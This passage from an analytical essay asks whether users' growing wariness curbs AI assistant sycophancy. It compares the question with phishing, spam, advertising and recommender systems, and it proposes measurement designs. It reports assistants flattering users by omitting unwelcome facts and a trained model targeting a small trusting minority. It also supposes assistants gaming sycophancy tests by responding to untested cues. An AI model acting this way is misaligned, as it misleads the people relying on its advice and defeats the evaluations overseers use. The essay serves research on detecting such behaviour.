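| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
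| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks on the login email by about two-thirds but hardly changed clicks on the vacation email. This may be because people already associate account problems with fraud, while a change to their vacation looks like normal office business. That would fit the idea that wariness works best against tactics people can name, but the pattern isn't consistent. Training didn't help with the Outlook email and helped somewhat with the dress-code one. Ho and colleagues also didn't rate the emails for subtlety.

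More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who started one without finishing, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Earlier laboratory studies, in which volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, found larger benefits. Ho and colleagues also cite research in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their original level within four or five months.

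In a later study by Lain's team, training reportedly worked no better than emails warning people about the consequences of failing another phishing test. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. News reports about AI flattery may work similarly, making users suspicious for a while without teaching them to notice when an assistant leaves out something important, such as a revenue forecast.

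Warnings attached to particular emails worked much better. Lain and colleagues also divided the employees into three equal groups, two of which saw a warning above each simulated phishing email. People clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with one that listed reasons for suspicion. The difference between the two warnings wasn't significant. In practice, such warnings depend on software that can recognise a suspicious message, and nobody has an equally reliable way to recognise when an AI assistant's answer pleases the user by leaving something out.

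A wary minority can also protect everyone else. The company in Lain and colleagues' trial gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Although only 29% of the participants used it, employees' reports exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody at the company had seen before. Employees reported the simulated emails quickly enough to suggest that the company could detect a new campaign within minutes. The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 worked similarly.

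Neither trial shows what happens when phishers adapt, because the organisations chose the emails and did not revise them in response to what employees had learned. The trials also can't show whether people can still tell human-written emails from AI-written ones, because they didn't compare the two. Employees may fall for phishing written with current models more often than they fell for the trial emails. The gap between the login and vacation emails suggests one reason, which is that a sender who could easily try many topics would gain more from finding an effective one than training would take away.

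### Why some scammers don't become subtler

Growing suspicion doesn't always favour subtle messages. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that scammers tell an absurd story about West African riches because it repels people who would never pay. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation. A scammer loses money on people who answer, ask questions and eventually back out.

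Herley's model starts with the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, d. The scammer gains G from each of them and loses C on everyone else. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

d > C/(G + C).

If 1 person in 100 would pay, a scammer profits from pursuing everyone only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Otherwise the scammer has to pick out likely victims, who identify themselves by replying to an implausible story.

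Suppose a plausible email gets 1,000 replies, 10 from people who will pay, while an absurd one gets 50 replies, 8 from people who will pay. Each payer brings in $2,000, and each wasted conversation costs $30. The plausible email loses $9,700, because its 990 wasted conversations cost more than the payers bring in. The absurd one earns $14,740 despite finding fewer victims. These numbers are invented, and Herley's argument is an economic model rather than a record of what scammers earn.

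The result depends on the cost of conversation. If a chatbot handled the replies for $1 each, the plausible email would earn $19,010 and the absurd one $15,958. Cheap AI could therefore make some scams more believable, because scammers would no longer have a reason to put sceptics off.

Wariness can also make a scam unprofitable. Herley calculates that when likely victims become ten times rarer, the number of victims a scammer finds can fall more than a thousandfold. The scammer has to choose targets more selectively, but has few past victims from which to learn what they have in common. A developer collecting ratings doesn't have this problem, because users supply them at almost no cost. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target even a very small minority of users.

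Developers also have little reason to save effort by driving sceptics away, since another conversation costs them little and a departing subscriber costs them money. But sceptics may leave anyway, and training on the ratings of the users who remain could keep an assistant's praise obvious even as the public grows warier. A developer could then accidentally filter out sceptics, which scammers benefit from doing.

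### Where assistants differ from spammers

Spammers intend to deceive, and they can invent tactics, test them and copy one another. Training can reinforce only behaviour that an assistant already sometimes produces, so the speed at which spam changed is a poor guide to how quickly flattery might change. But adaptation doesn't require intent. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer was an algorithm that minimised costs, and the booking model in Williams and colleagues' experiment also replaced a blocked tactic with another.

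Unlike a phisher, an assistant can also succeed honestly, by earning good ratings for useful answers. When a trick fails, a phisher can only try another or give up, but training may replace an assistant's failed flattery with a better answer. Flattery would therefore probably become subtler less often than spam does. Advertising is a closer parallel, since many advertised products are worth buying. However, honest answers have to earn ratings competitive with those of flattering ones, and in several of the rating experiments they didn't.

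Because assistants are mostly useful, their users also lose more by rejecting too much. Dalvi and colleagues compared filters that treated blocking a legitimate email as 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than letting spam through. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages at the lowest penalty, 124 at the middle one and 165 at the highest. Someone who relies on an assistant for good advice may similarly put up with some flattery to avoid dismissing justified praise or reassurance.

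Phishers often need to succeed only once. In Ho and colleagues' trial, 9.7% of employees had clicked on at least one simulated phishing link by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth, although most individual emails fooled far fewer people. An assistant's users can learn its habits over many answers, but each answer is also another chance to miss something. If a user had a 90% chance of noticing each flattering omission, independently of the others, they would have a 65% chance of missing at least one across ten answers that each contained one. Missing just the omission about the forecast could be enough to mislead the café owner.

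Repeated use also lets an assistant with memory learn about the user, which most bulk spammers can't do. Personal answers make it harder for users to protect one another. An employee who reports a phishing email can help warn the many colleagues who received the same message, but few other users would receive the same review of the café plan.

The biggest difference from spam is that an assistant's developer can change what training rewards. Email providers can block spam, but they can't change what spammers want. A developer can penalise omissions, or stop rewarding approval in situations where people tend to reward flattery. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days, which nobody could have done to a spam campaign. But the developer also controls both the assistant and the tests meant to catch flattery, and may profit when users enjoy the result. If it leaves the reward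 in place and relies on users to become suspicious, the phishing trials suggest that general warnings will do little to protect them.

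## Advertising and recommender systems, whose audiences learn

Search engines, news feeds and music apps resemble AI assistants more closely than spam does. Companies tune them on clicks, ratings and time spent. The same people use them for months or years, and much of what they get is worth having. These companies have studied user learning, a lasting change in how people respond to something because of their earlier exposure to it. Some of their experiments lasted years, while the longest chatbot experiment described earlier lasted three weeks.

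### Looking past the banners

Jan Panero Benway and David Lane reported in 1998 that people often overlook the banners that web designers make most conspicuous, and they called this effect banner blindness. Benway's thesis, *Banner blindness*, describes controlled experiments in which people searched web pages for specific items. They missed banners more often when the banners were higher on the page, farther from the other links. They also missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements, and animating banners didn't make people notice them more.

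These people seem to have ignored a whole area of the page, rather than judging and rejecting each banner. Banner blindness is therefore a weaker example of wariness than its name suggests, and these experiments don't show how the habit formed. The habit also made people likely to miss banners that offered exactly what they wanted.

Benway also gave single items in a list of search results a brightly coloured background, and people chose those items more often and more quickly. An advertiser could conclude that ads belong inside the list. Using plain text isn't enough to get an ad noticed, though. *Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people overlook text ads too, more often at the right of the page than at the top.

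### How Google isolated what users had learned

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. Showing more ads raises clicks at once, but it may also gradually change how willing people are to click on any ad. They may become less willing (ads blindness) or, if the ads are good, more willing (ads sightedness). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how Google measured these changes. The article summarises their 2015 paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*.

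An ordinary A/B test can't separate the two effects. Suppose group A sees the usual ads and group B sees more of them for three months. The difference in clicks at the end reflects both what is on the page that day and what people have learned. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and other updates to the search engine. The Google team found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

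The team solved this by showing both groups identical ads after the long experiment ended. Any difference in their clicks during this later period had to come from their earlier experience. The team also ran a similar period before the experiment to check that the groups started out alike. But Google learned nothing until the treatment was over, which could take months.

To follow the learning as it happened, the team added another group that it chose afresh every day. These people saw group B's ads for one day, but had seen the usual ads on nearly every day before that. On any given day, they and group B saw ads chosen in the same way, but only group B had months of experience with them. The difference between their click rates showed how much group B had learned so far. (Google identified people by their browser cookies, so "people" here means browsers.)

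Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for 10 changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's average willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The same learning rate fitted all 10 curves reasonably well. The curves describe whole groups, so individuals may have changed more suddenly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra ads immediately raise total clicks by 10%, but people's willingness to click on each ad eventually falls by 12%, with half of that fall in the first 60 days.

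| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Total clicks compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.8% | +8.0% |
| 90 days | 7.8% | +1.5% |
| Eventually | 12.0% | −3.2% |

The extra ads would come out ahead in a two-week or a three-month test, although they eventually reduce clicks. A short test of a flattering assistant could mislead in the same way if users took months to become wary.

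People learned from the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant an ad was to the search and how good the page behind it was. The blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) points out that showing more ads tends to lower their average quality because the search engine has to use weaker ones. The researchers built a model that predicted long-term learning from measures available in a short test. Each example used to build it usually took about three months to produce, so they had few examples and kept the model simple.

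Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, so that an ad's rank depended partly on its long-term effect on users. It later also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

This is the strongest known case in which an audience's learning corrected a company's incentive. People clicked less, without needing to complain or understand how the ads worked, and Google measured the loss and improved what it showed them. However, the account comes from Google employees. They also found the effects of changes to the user interface much harder to model than those of ad quality. Their results are therefore little help in predicting what happens when a company makes ads harder to recognise, which is the change that would most resemble subtler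 flattery.

### Ads that look like articles

Native advertising is paid content made to resemble whatever surrounds it, such as a sponsored article on a news site. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested how well people recognise it. They showed participants a sponsored article and varied the wording and position of the label disclosing the sponsor. Fewer than one in ten participants in the first experiment identified the article as advertising. Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski later found a similarly low rate in a larger sample of American adults.

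People who did recognise the ads generally judged them more harshly. The earlier payoff example has the same two conditions, a penalty for noticed persuasion and a low chance of noticing it, which together keep implicit flattery worthwhile. Clear words such as "advertising" helped people recognise the ads, and so did placing the label in the middle or at the bottom of the article instead of above the headline.

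Banner blindness probably encouraged the spread of native advertising, but it wasn't the only cause. Phones have little room for banners at the side of a page, and social media feeds are a single column, so every ad has to sit among the posts. The experiments show that most readers don't recognize native ads as advertising, but they don't show that advertisers adopted the format because readers had become wary.

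An ad that blends in can still be useful. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine experiment in which people who saw the usual number of ads were more satisfied than people who saw 17% fewer. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* suggests this may be because the ads included new websites missing from the ordinary results. Praise can be useful too, since someone planning a café can learn from a compliment which parts of the plan to keep.

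### Years of ads

The music service Pandora interrupts songs with audio ads, which are hard for listeners to miss. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million Pandora listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Each of nine groups got a different combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora couldn't always find a suitable ad to play, so the groups differed less than planned, but the highest group still heard more than twice as many ads as the lowest.

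Listeners with more ads listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were more likely to stop using Pandora. A one-month experiment would have underestimated their sensitivity to ads by a factor of three. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. When Goli and colleagues analysed ordinary usage data as if there had been no experiment, they got the opposite result, that more ads would reduce subscriptions. An AI company that estimated the effect of flattery from its usage records could make the same kind of mistake.

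*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) applied Google's experimental design to the ads in LinkedIn's news feed. It compared members who always saw a given density of ads with members who saw it in only 0.42% of cases. As at Google, members became less likely to click over time when the density was high and more likely to when it was low. But after three months this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one.

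The LinkedIn team kept the quality of ads constant and changed only the spacing between them. If people learn from the quality of ads whether to ignore them, as Google found, this may explain why LinkedIn's members learned less. They may also have needed more time, because most of the long-term effects were still growing when the team reported them. Daily users adjusted more quickly than occasional users.

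Facebook's users seem to mind ads even less. Since 2013 the company has kept a random 0.5% of users almost free of ads. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, asked 53,166 people in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for various sums. Some of the offers were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median person in the nearly ad-free group wanted $31.95, and the median person who saw ads wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

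Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, got a similar result without Facebook's help. They recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension, which hid 82% of ads for some of them. Hiding the ads raised these users' time on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect on their overall use stayed small for 19 weeks.

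For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads that Facebook had chosen for someone else. These people clicked on far fewer ads, and in the long run spent 13% less time on Facebook. Like Google's searchers, they reacted to how well the ads suited them. In response, Facebook's system began to supply less closely targeted ads to people who had seen the replacements, but it did not change the number of ads it supplied to people whose ads the extension hid.

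Together these experiments suggest that people push back strongly against interruptions they can't avoid, but weakly against things they can scroll past. Compliments at the start of an answer are easy to scroll past, and the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study reported doing so. An AI company might therefore lose very few users over unnecessary praise, even if most users found it tiresome.

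The Pandora studies also show that wariness can take a long time to appear in people's behaviour. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) analyses a later experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening took over a year to settle after the number of ads changed. Subscriptions settled in less than six months. If people adjust to a flattering assistant as slowly, the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues ended long before most of the change would have occurred.

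A company that knows how people learn won't necessarily treat everyone better. The same paper calculated that Pandora could earn 7% more profit from subscriptions, without losing advertising profit, by giving some listeners more ads and others fewer. Consumers would be about 2% worse off on average. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model predicts that a platform will show the most ads to the people who mind them least. Consistent with this, they found that lasting differences between users accounted for 67% of the daily variation in Facebook's share of ads. By the same logic, an AI assistant that targeted its users would impose most on those who mind least.

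### Clickbait after the crackdown

Clickbait headlines attract clicks by exaggerating or by withholding the fact that readers want to know. A feed that ranks articles by clicks will rank such articles highly even if they disappoint readers. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would demote clickbait by ranking an article lower if most readers came straight back to Facebook after clicking, or if few of them liked or discussed it. In 2016 Facebook added a system that recognised phrases common in clickbait headlines.

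A writer can get past a phrase detector by rewording the headline, much as spammers reworded their emails. To keep readers on the page, a publisher has to offer an article that holds their attention. But time on the page is an imperfect measure of quality, because a long, misleading article can hold attention too.

In *The evolution of online news headlines* (2025), Pietro Nickl, Mehdi Moussaïd and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen studied about 40 million headlines from English-language news sites. Over two decades, headlines grew longer and more negative, and used more linguistic features associated with clickbait. Facebook's changes may have pushed out the crudest phrases while publishers kept milder techniques that still attracted clicks.

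The headlines alone can't confirm this explanation, though. Publishers had many reasons to change their style, including search engines and the move from print to phones. Readers may also have tired of headlines such as "You won't believe what happened next", but platforms were demoting them in the same years, so a decline wouldn't show whether readers or platforms had caused it. OpenAI's frequent changes to ChatGPT's tone create the same problem.

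### People who rate strategically

So far, clicks and listening hours have served as measures of what people wanted. But some people choose their clicks to influence what they will see later. Someone may skip a silly video they would enjoy to avoid being shown dozens more.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users in which nearly 60% said they deliberately shaped their feeds. One gave likes to animal videos and comedy when the feed became too dark. Another watched videos in the right category to the end, even when they weren't interesting. The sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, whose workers may think about algorithms more than most people do.

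Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, observed this behaviour directly. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions, and kept 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences in the music can't explain the result.

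People also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were planning ahead and not just following a hint. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some kept several accounts for different moods or used a private browsing mode to hide their interests.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will pick what they like best, and that strategic behaviour will be "relatively limited". The music experiment doesn't settle whether this is right, because the researchers measured people's behaviour just after telling them which signals the algorithm used. Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess the signals, and they may forget about the algorithm while enjoying a song.

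Strategic ratings can also make an assistant needlessly cold. A user who likes an occasional compliment might still give every compliment a thumbs-down to make sure the assistant learns to be critical. The incentive to rate this way is weak when millions of people share one assistant, since a single rating hardly changes its behavior. It would be much stronger if the assistant remembered each user's ratings and adapted to them.

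Haupt and colleagues modelled a similar problem, in which a platform first shows new users a variety of content, then uses their choices to decide what to recommend. Suppose a small group likes both jazz and pop, while most users like only pop. Members of the small group may skip pop songs they would have enjoyed, because listening to them would make them look like everyone else and the platform would stop recommending jazz. This happens even though the platform's goals exactly match its users'. Suggested remedies include recommending minority interests more often and letting people enjoy something without affecting their future recommendations.

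A company can also respond by switching to signals that people don't know about, but Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) argue in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that users will then adapt to the new signals, prompting the company to switch again. If users become careful with likes, a platform may measure how long they pause over each post, and once they find out, they will change how they scroll. In the paper's model, strategic users can help a platform at first by giving it clearer signals than they otherwise would. But their behaviour depends on the current algorithm, so the data don't reliably predict how they would respond to a different one.

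The paper instead proposes giving users less reason to behave strategically. It calls an algorithm κ-trustworthy if users gain nothing by behaving strategically and receive an average benefit of at least κ. Platforms could move closer to this by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. ChatGPT's selectable styles are a step in that direction, but only for tone.

### When the system changes what people like

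An audience can also learn to prefer what a system already provides. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period. This training rewards a system for making its users easier to satisfy. If people with strong tastes for one kind of video watch more than people with mixed tastes, the system can increase engagement by strengthening those tastes.

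The researchers simulated users whose preferences changed with what they saw. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove everyone's preferences toward the same point. One that considered only the next click had a weaker version of the same effect. The researchers then trained a separate model on records of past interactions, and it could predict these shifts for recommenders that were not in those records.

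To judge whether a shift was worrying, they compared users' preferences with those they would have had under a "safe" alternative, such as choosing from random recommendations. In simplified notation, the difference is:

D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ]

Here xₜ describes the item a user chose at time t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and sₜ is the preferences the user would have had under the safe alternative. Suppose a user values a video at 0.8 but would have valued it at 0.3 under the safe alternative. Choosing that video adds 0.5 to the total. Recommenders trained with a penalty on large totals still engaged users but shifted their preferences less.

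A similar process could make users less wary of flattery. An assistant trained on long-term approval would earn better ratings if its users came to expect reassurance and found plain advice harsh. Its flattery would not need to become subtler, because users would object to it less. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot's lead in making people feel understood grew over time, which is compatible with this idea. But the participants may simply have got to know their chatbot better, without changing what they wanted from advice.

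The evidence that recommenders have lasting effects on real people's preferences is also mixed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts occur in practice. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations had large effects, but these quickly shrank, and in some cases disappeared, once the experiment ended. However, short exposure to podcast recommendations is a milder test than years of confiding in an assistant.

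### What separated correction from disguise

Correction was most likely when people could discover that they had been let down. Someone who clicks on a poor search ad sees the poor page within seconds and can be warier of the next ad. A reader who mistakes a sponsored article for journalism gets no such feedback, so they can't learn from the mistake. The café owner whose assistant ignored the revenue forecast is in nearly the same position, at least until the café opens.

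The discovery also had to change a metric that the company tracked for long enough. Google lost clicks and Pandora lost listening hours, and both ran experiments that could detect the loss. Facebook's users lost some time to ads but valued the service about as much as before, so the company was under little pressure to show fewer ads. When users' behaviour doesn't reveal dissatisfaction, a company has to ask them about it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends signals that reflect people's considered preferences, such as surveys and direct questions about what they want to see.

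It also mattered that Google bore most of the loss from misleading ads. A misleading ad makes people less willing to click on any of Google's ads, which hurts the advertiser only a little but gives Google a reason to keep such ads out. A news site that disguises advertising can keep the payment while making readers trust other news outlets less too. AI companies fall between the two, since a user who catches ChatGPT flattering them may leave it, but may also start to doubt deserved praise from Claude or Gemini.

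Finally, improving the product had to be more profitable than hiding the problem. Google could show fewer, more relevant ads, and people responded by clicking on them. An AI developer can benefit in the same way only if users eventually value an honest warning about their plans more than the comfort of not hearing it.

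## How to detect a shift toward subtler approval-seeking

Suppose a company reports that its assistant openly praises users in 15% of answers, down from 40%. The assistant may have become more honest, or it may now leave out unwelcome facts instead of giving compliments. Counting compliments can't distinguish the two. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats open praise as something to measure separately from the implicit affirmation that ELEPHANT covers, since praise and agreement can occur independently.

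A pass/fail score can hide even more. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had an AI judge score Gemini models' answers for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The judge also rated how far each answer refused the request, which gave a pass/fail verdict. The verdict explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores, largely because many of the prompts, like a request for praise of a café plan, asked for nothing that a model should refuse.

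### Did the users change, or the model?

The reward for flattery can fall because users have become warier, because the model has changed, or both. An example with invented numbers shows how to separate these causes. Suppose that, on a 100-point rating scale, overt flattery appears in 40% of answers and raises their ratings by 10 points, while implicit flattery appears in 20% and raises them by 6. Together they add 5.2 points to the average rating (0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 6).

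Users then become wary of compliments, and the premium for overt flattery falls to 2 points. This user learning cuts the total gain from flattery on the same answers by 3.2 points, to 2.0. After retraining, the model flatters overtly in 15% of answers and implicitly in 45%. This change in the model's behaviour, called model drift, raises the total by 1.0 point, to 3.0.

If no answer contains both kinds of flattery, the assistant flatters in 60% of its answers throughout. But comparing only the start and the end would show far fewer compliments and a smaller reward for flattery. A model that had cut its compliments to 15% and left implicit flattery at 20% would score the same on a test for open praise.

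The two changes are easier to see when each model meets each group of users.

| Points that flattery adds | Early users | Later users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (40% overt, 20% implicit) | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| New model (15% overt, 45% implicit) | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The new mixture would have lost a point with the early users, but it gains a point with the later ones. This reversal is better evidence of co-adaptation than a rise in implicit flattery alone. A new system prompt could also make an assistant more evasive, but it would be a coincidence if update after update moved toward whatever current users reward. Researchers should report all four figures in the table because the split between model drift and user learning depends on the order of the steps. If the model had changed first, model drift would have removed 1.0 point and user learning 1.2.

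Measuring the premium for each form of approval-seeking directly takes far fewer ratings than detecting a small change in the average rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 9,800 ratings of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point recovery in the average. Detecting the 8-point fall in the premium for overt flattery would take only about 300 ratings for each combination of answer type (flattering or plain) and user group (early or later).

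### Old answers for new users

To measure user learning, researchers can save a set of answers and have a new group of users rate it every few months. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the ratings must come from the users or their circumstances.

The set should consist of pairs. For overt flattery, a pair could be a review of a café plan and the same review without its compliments. Implicit flattery, such as leaving out a problem with the plan's forecast, is harder to isolate, because adding the problem back also makes the review more useful. A fairer pair would compare the review that omits the problem with one that omits an equally important strength. Both are incomplete, but only the first omission is likely to please the owner.

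As saved answers become dated, people used to better assistants may rate all of them lower. This should affect both answers in a pair, so the gap between them is more reliable than either rating. If wary users abandon the assistant, the next group of users will seem more trusting even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore recruit each group in the same way and include people who have stopped using the assistant.

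Ratings alone don't show whether people noticed the flattery. The questionnaire by Rehani and colleagues could help, because it scores obsequiousness and uncritical agreement separately. If later groups found the same answers more obsequious than earlier groups did but rated them just as highly, they would be noticing the flattery but not minding it. In the study's third sample, the questionnaire separated the two chatbots more clearly in moral conversations than in personal ones, so each group should see the same mix of topics.

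People may also judge advice about a stranger's café differently from advice about their own. At greater expense, researchers could keep the old model running and let people in each new group ask it about their own plans.

### Old prompts for new models

Detecting model drift requires giving the same prompts to successive models. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight models from three generations of Gemini and collected 8,830 answers. Without added instructions, average sycophancy rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in generation 2.5. But across all test conditions, the best generation 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Someone who tested only those two models would have missed the rise and fall in between.

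The judge also has to stay fixed. Keough used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested. The software could switch to another judge when it reached a usage limit, and it kept no record of which judge scored each answer. The human check was weak too, because the five raters included Keough and three family members. A safer method is to score old and new answers together, in random order, with a judge from another company.

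Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models using fixed opening messages. They calculated that even if the slight upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 were real, models would take another 10.1 years to become as sycophantic as the most flattering chatbot in the experiment. This is reassuring about the overall level of sycophancy, but a trend across eight companies could hide a change in the form it takes within one product.

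Researchers should also record the date and the means of access, because a model can change while its name stays the same, as the reversal in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* showed. Answers also vary by chance. When Klem and Peters sent each Reddit post to the public apps three times, all three answers received the same mark on a given measure only 76% of the time. Averages over 1,000 prompts were much steadier, and 15 of the 16 comparisons between app and API led to the same conclusion regardless of the run. Klem and Peters have released 57,000 answers and the tool that collected them, so others can repeat the test on later versions.

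### Did experience cause the change?

Later users may rate compliments lower because of their experience with assistants, or for some unrelated reason. A randomised experiment can distinguish between these explanations. In an adaptation of the design that Hohnhold and colleagues used for ads, one group would use the ordinary assistant for six months while a larger group used a plainer version. Each day, a few people drawn at random from the larger group would get the ordinary assistant for that day. If these people rated its compliments higher than the long-term group did, the difference would come from experience. At the end, everyone would rate the same answers.

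Memory would have to be off, or the assistant might treat the groups differently. Almost everyone has already used a chatbot, so the experiment would measure further learning in one group and perhaps forgetting in the other.

The experiment would also miss what people learn from one another. A screenshot of absurd praise reaches both groups and can make both wary. Hohnhold and colleagues describe a similar limitation in ad experiments, which randomise users and so can't measure how advertisers react. Assigning whole workplaces instead of individuals would capture some of what people learn from each other.

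To test the rest of the loop, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on the experienced group's ratings and the other on the newcomers', then give both the same prompts. If the first copy praised users less and left out more bad news, the users' experience would have caused the shift from praise to omission. The developer wouldn't need to release either copy. Nobody has published such an experiment, although companies that already run A/B tests have most of what they would need.

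### Changing only the user's stated view

All these designs need a way to recognise flattery in an answer. One approach is to change the user's opinion, keep the facts the same, and see whether the answer changes. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a sentence such as "It's certainly A" to a question, then repeat the question with "It's certainly not A". The score is

S = log₁₀(P₊ / P₋)

where P₊ is the share of answers that choose A when the user favours it, and P₋ is the share that choose A when the user rejects it. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) A score of 0 means the user's view made no difference, while 0.3 means the model chose A twice as often when the user favoured it. The method needs neither a correct answer nor an AI judge.

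Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets. On Reddit quarrels, the user's push made a verdict roughly 3.3 times as common with Mistral Large 3, which averaged 0.52, and 1.3 times as common with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 0.13. Mistral's average rose to 1.35 when the task was to pick the better of two long answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero on debate questions, which means it tended to go against the user.

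SWAY accepts only one-word answers, which leave no room for praise or selective evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić note that it could handle longer answers if there were a reliable way to classify them. In the café example, the owner could write "I'm certain the forecast is sound" or "I'm certain the forecast is too high", and researchers could count how many reviews mentioned the problem in each case. But an assistant that never mentioned the forecast would score a perfect 0. Bhalla and Gligorić also haven't tested whether users would consider what SWAY measures to be sycophancy.

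Tests of written feedback measure something closer to ordinary flattery. Naveed and Fain asked four versions of GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. When the user claimed to like the work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 90% for the version told to agree with everything and 65% for the objective version. On this test the ordinary version looked as sycophantic as the one told to agree with everything, although it was much better at defending correct answers.

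Bhalla and Gligorić warn that if SWAY became a training target, models might learn superficial habits such as always disagreeing or hedging. Simply telling models not to be sycophantic had unpredictable effects, raising Llama 4 Scout's score and pushing Claude Haiku further into contradicting users. A better method was to show models worked examples of asking what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero, and Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence. Even so, training on it would only make answers depend less on the user's stated view, and wouldn't teach an assistant to raise a problem the user hadn't mentioned.

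### Giving two users the same flawed plan

Researchers could test for targeting by changing the user instead of the opinion, submitting the same café plan from two invented accounts. One account's history would include thanks for encouragement, and the other's would include complaints about compliments. The user who dislikes compliments may reasonably get a blunter tone, but both should learn that the plan's forecast is unrealistic. Researchers should therefore score each review on whether the assistant identifies the problem and conveys how serious it is.

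An average over all users would barely change if an assistant targeted a small group. Suppose an assistant points out the problem to 80% of wary users but only 20% of trusting ones, and trusting users make up 2% of the total. The overall rate would still be 78.8%. A random sample of 100 users would have a 13% chance of containing no trusting users. Williams and colleagues detected targeting of a group this small because they had built the two kinds of user themselves, while the standard benchmarks missed it.

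Each pair of accounts should differ in only one respect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a similar control in tests of personalisation, giving every model the same background and test question. Researchers could vary the account's age, or its owner's spelling or apparent confidence, to find out which cue matters.

Asking the model what it assumes about the user may also help reveal the shift. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model validated people more when it assumed that they wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.31 across 300 requests for advice). The correlation held in three versions of the model shaped by different descriptions of AI users but vanished (−0.02) in a fourth, shaped by antisocial ones. In that version, validation correlated instead with the assumption that the user was right (0.35). Researchers should ask about several assumptions, because the one that correlates with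 validation can differ between models.

Paired accounts reveal targeting only if they contain the cue that triggers it. If developers trained assistants to pass the test, the assistants might treat both users in each tested pair alike but still respond to other cues. They could also pass by saying nothing about the forecast to either user. Researchers would need to keep some cues secret and score both how often the warning appears and the gap between the two users.

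### Asking again once the outcome is known

Even a wary user may miss an omission until it causes trouble. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings depend on what people expect to happen, and that an assistant can raise those expectations with false promises. To address this, they propose hindsight feedback, collected after the person has seen the outcome.

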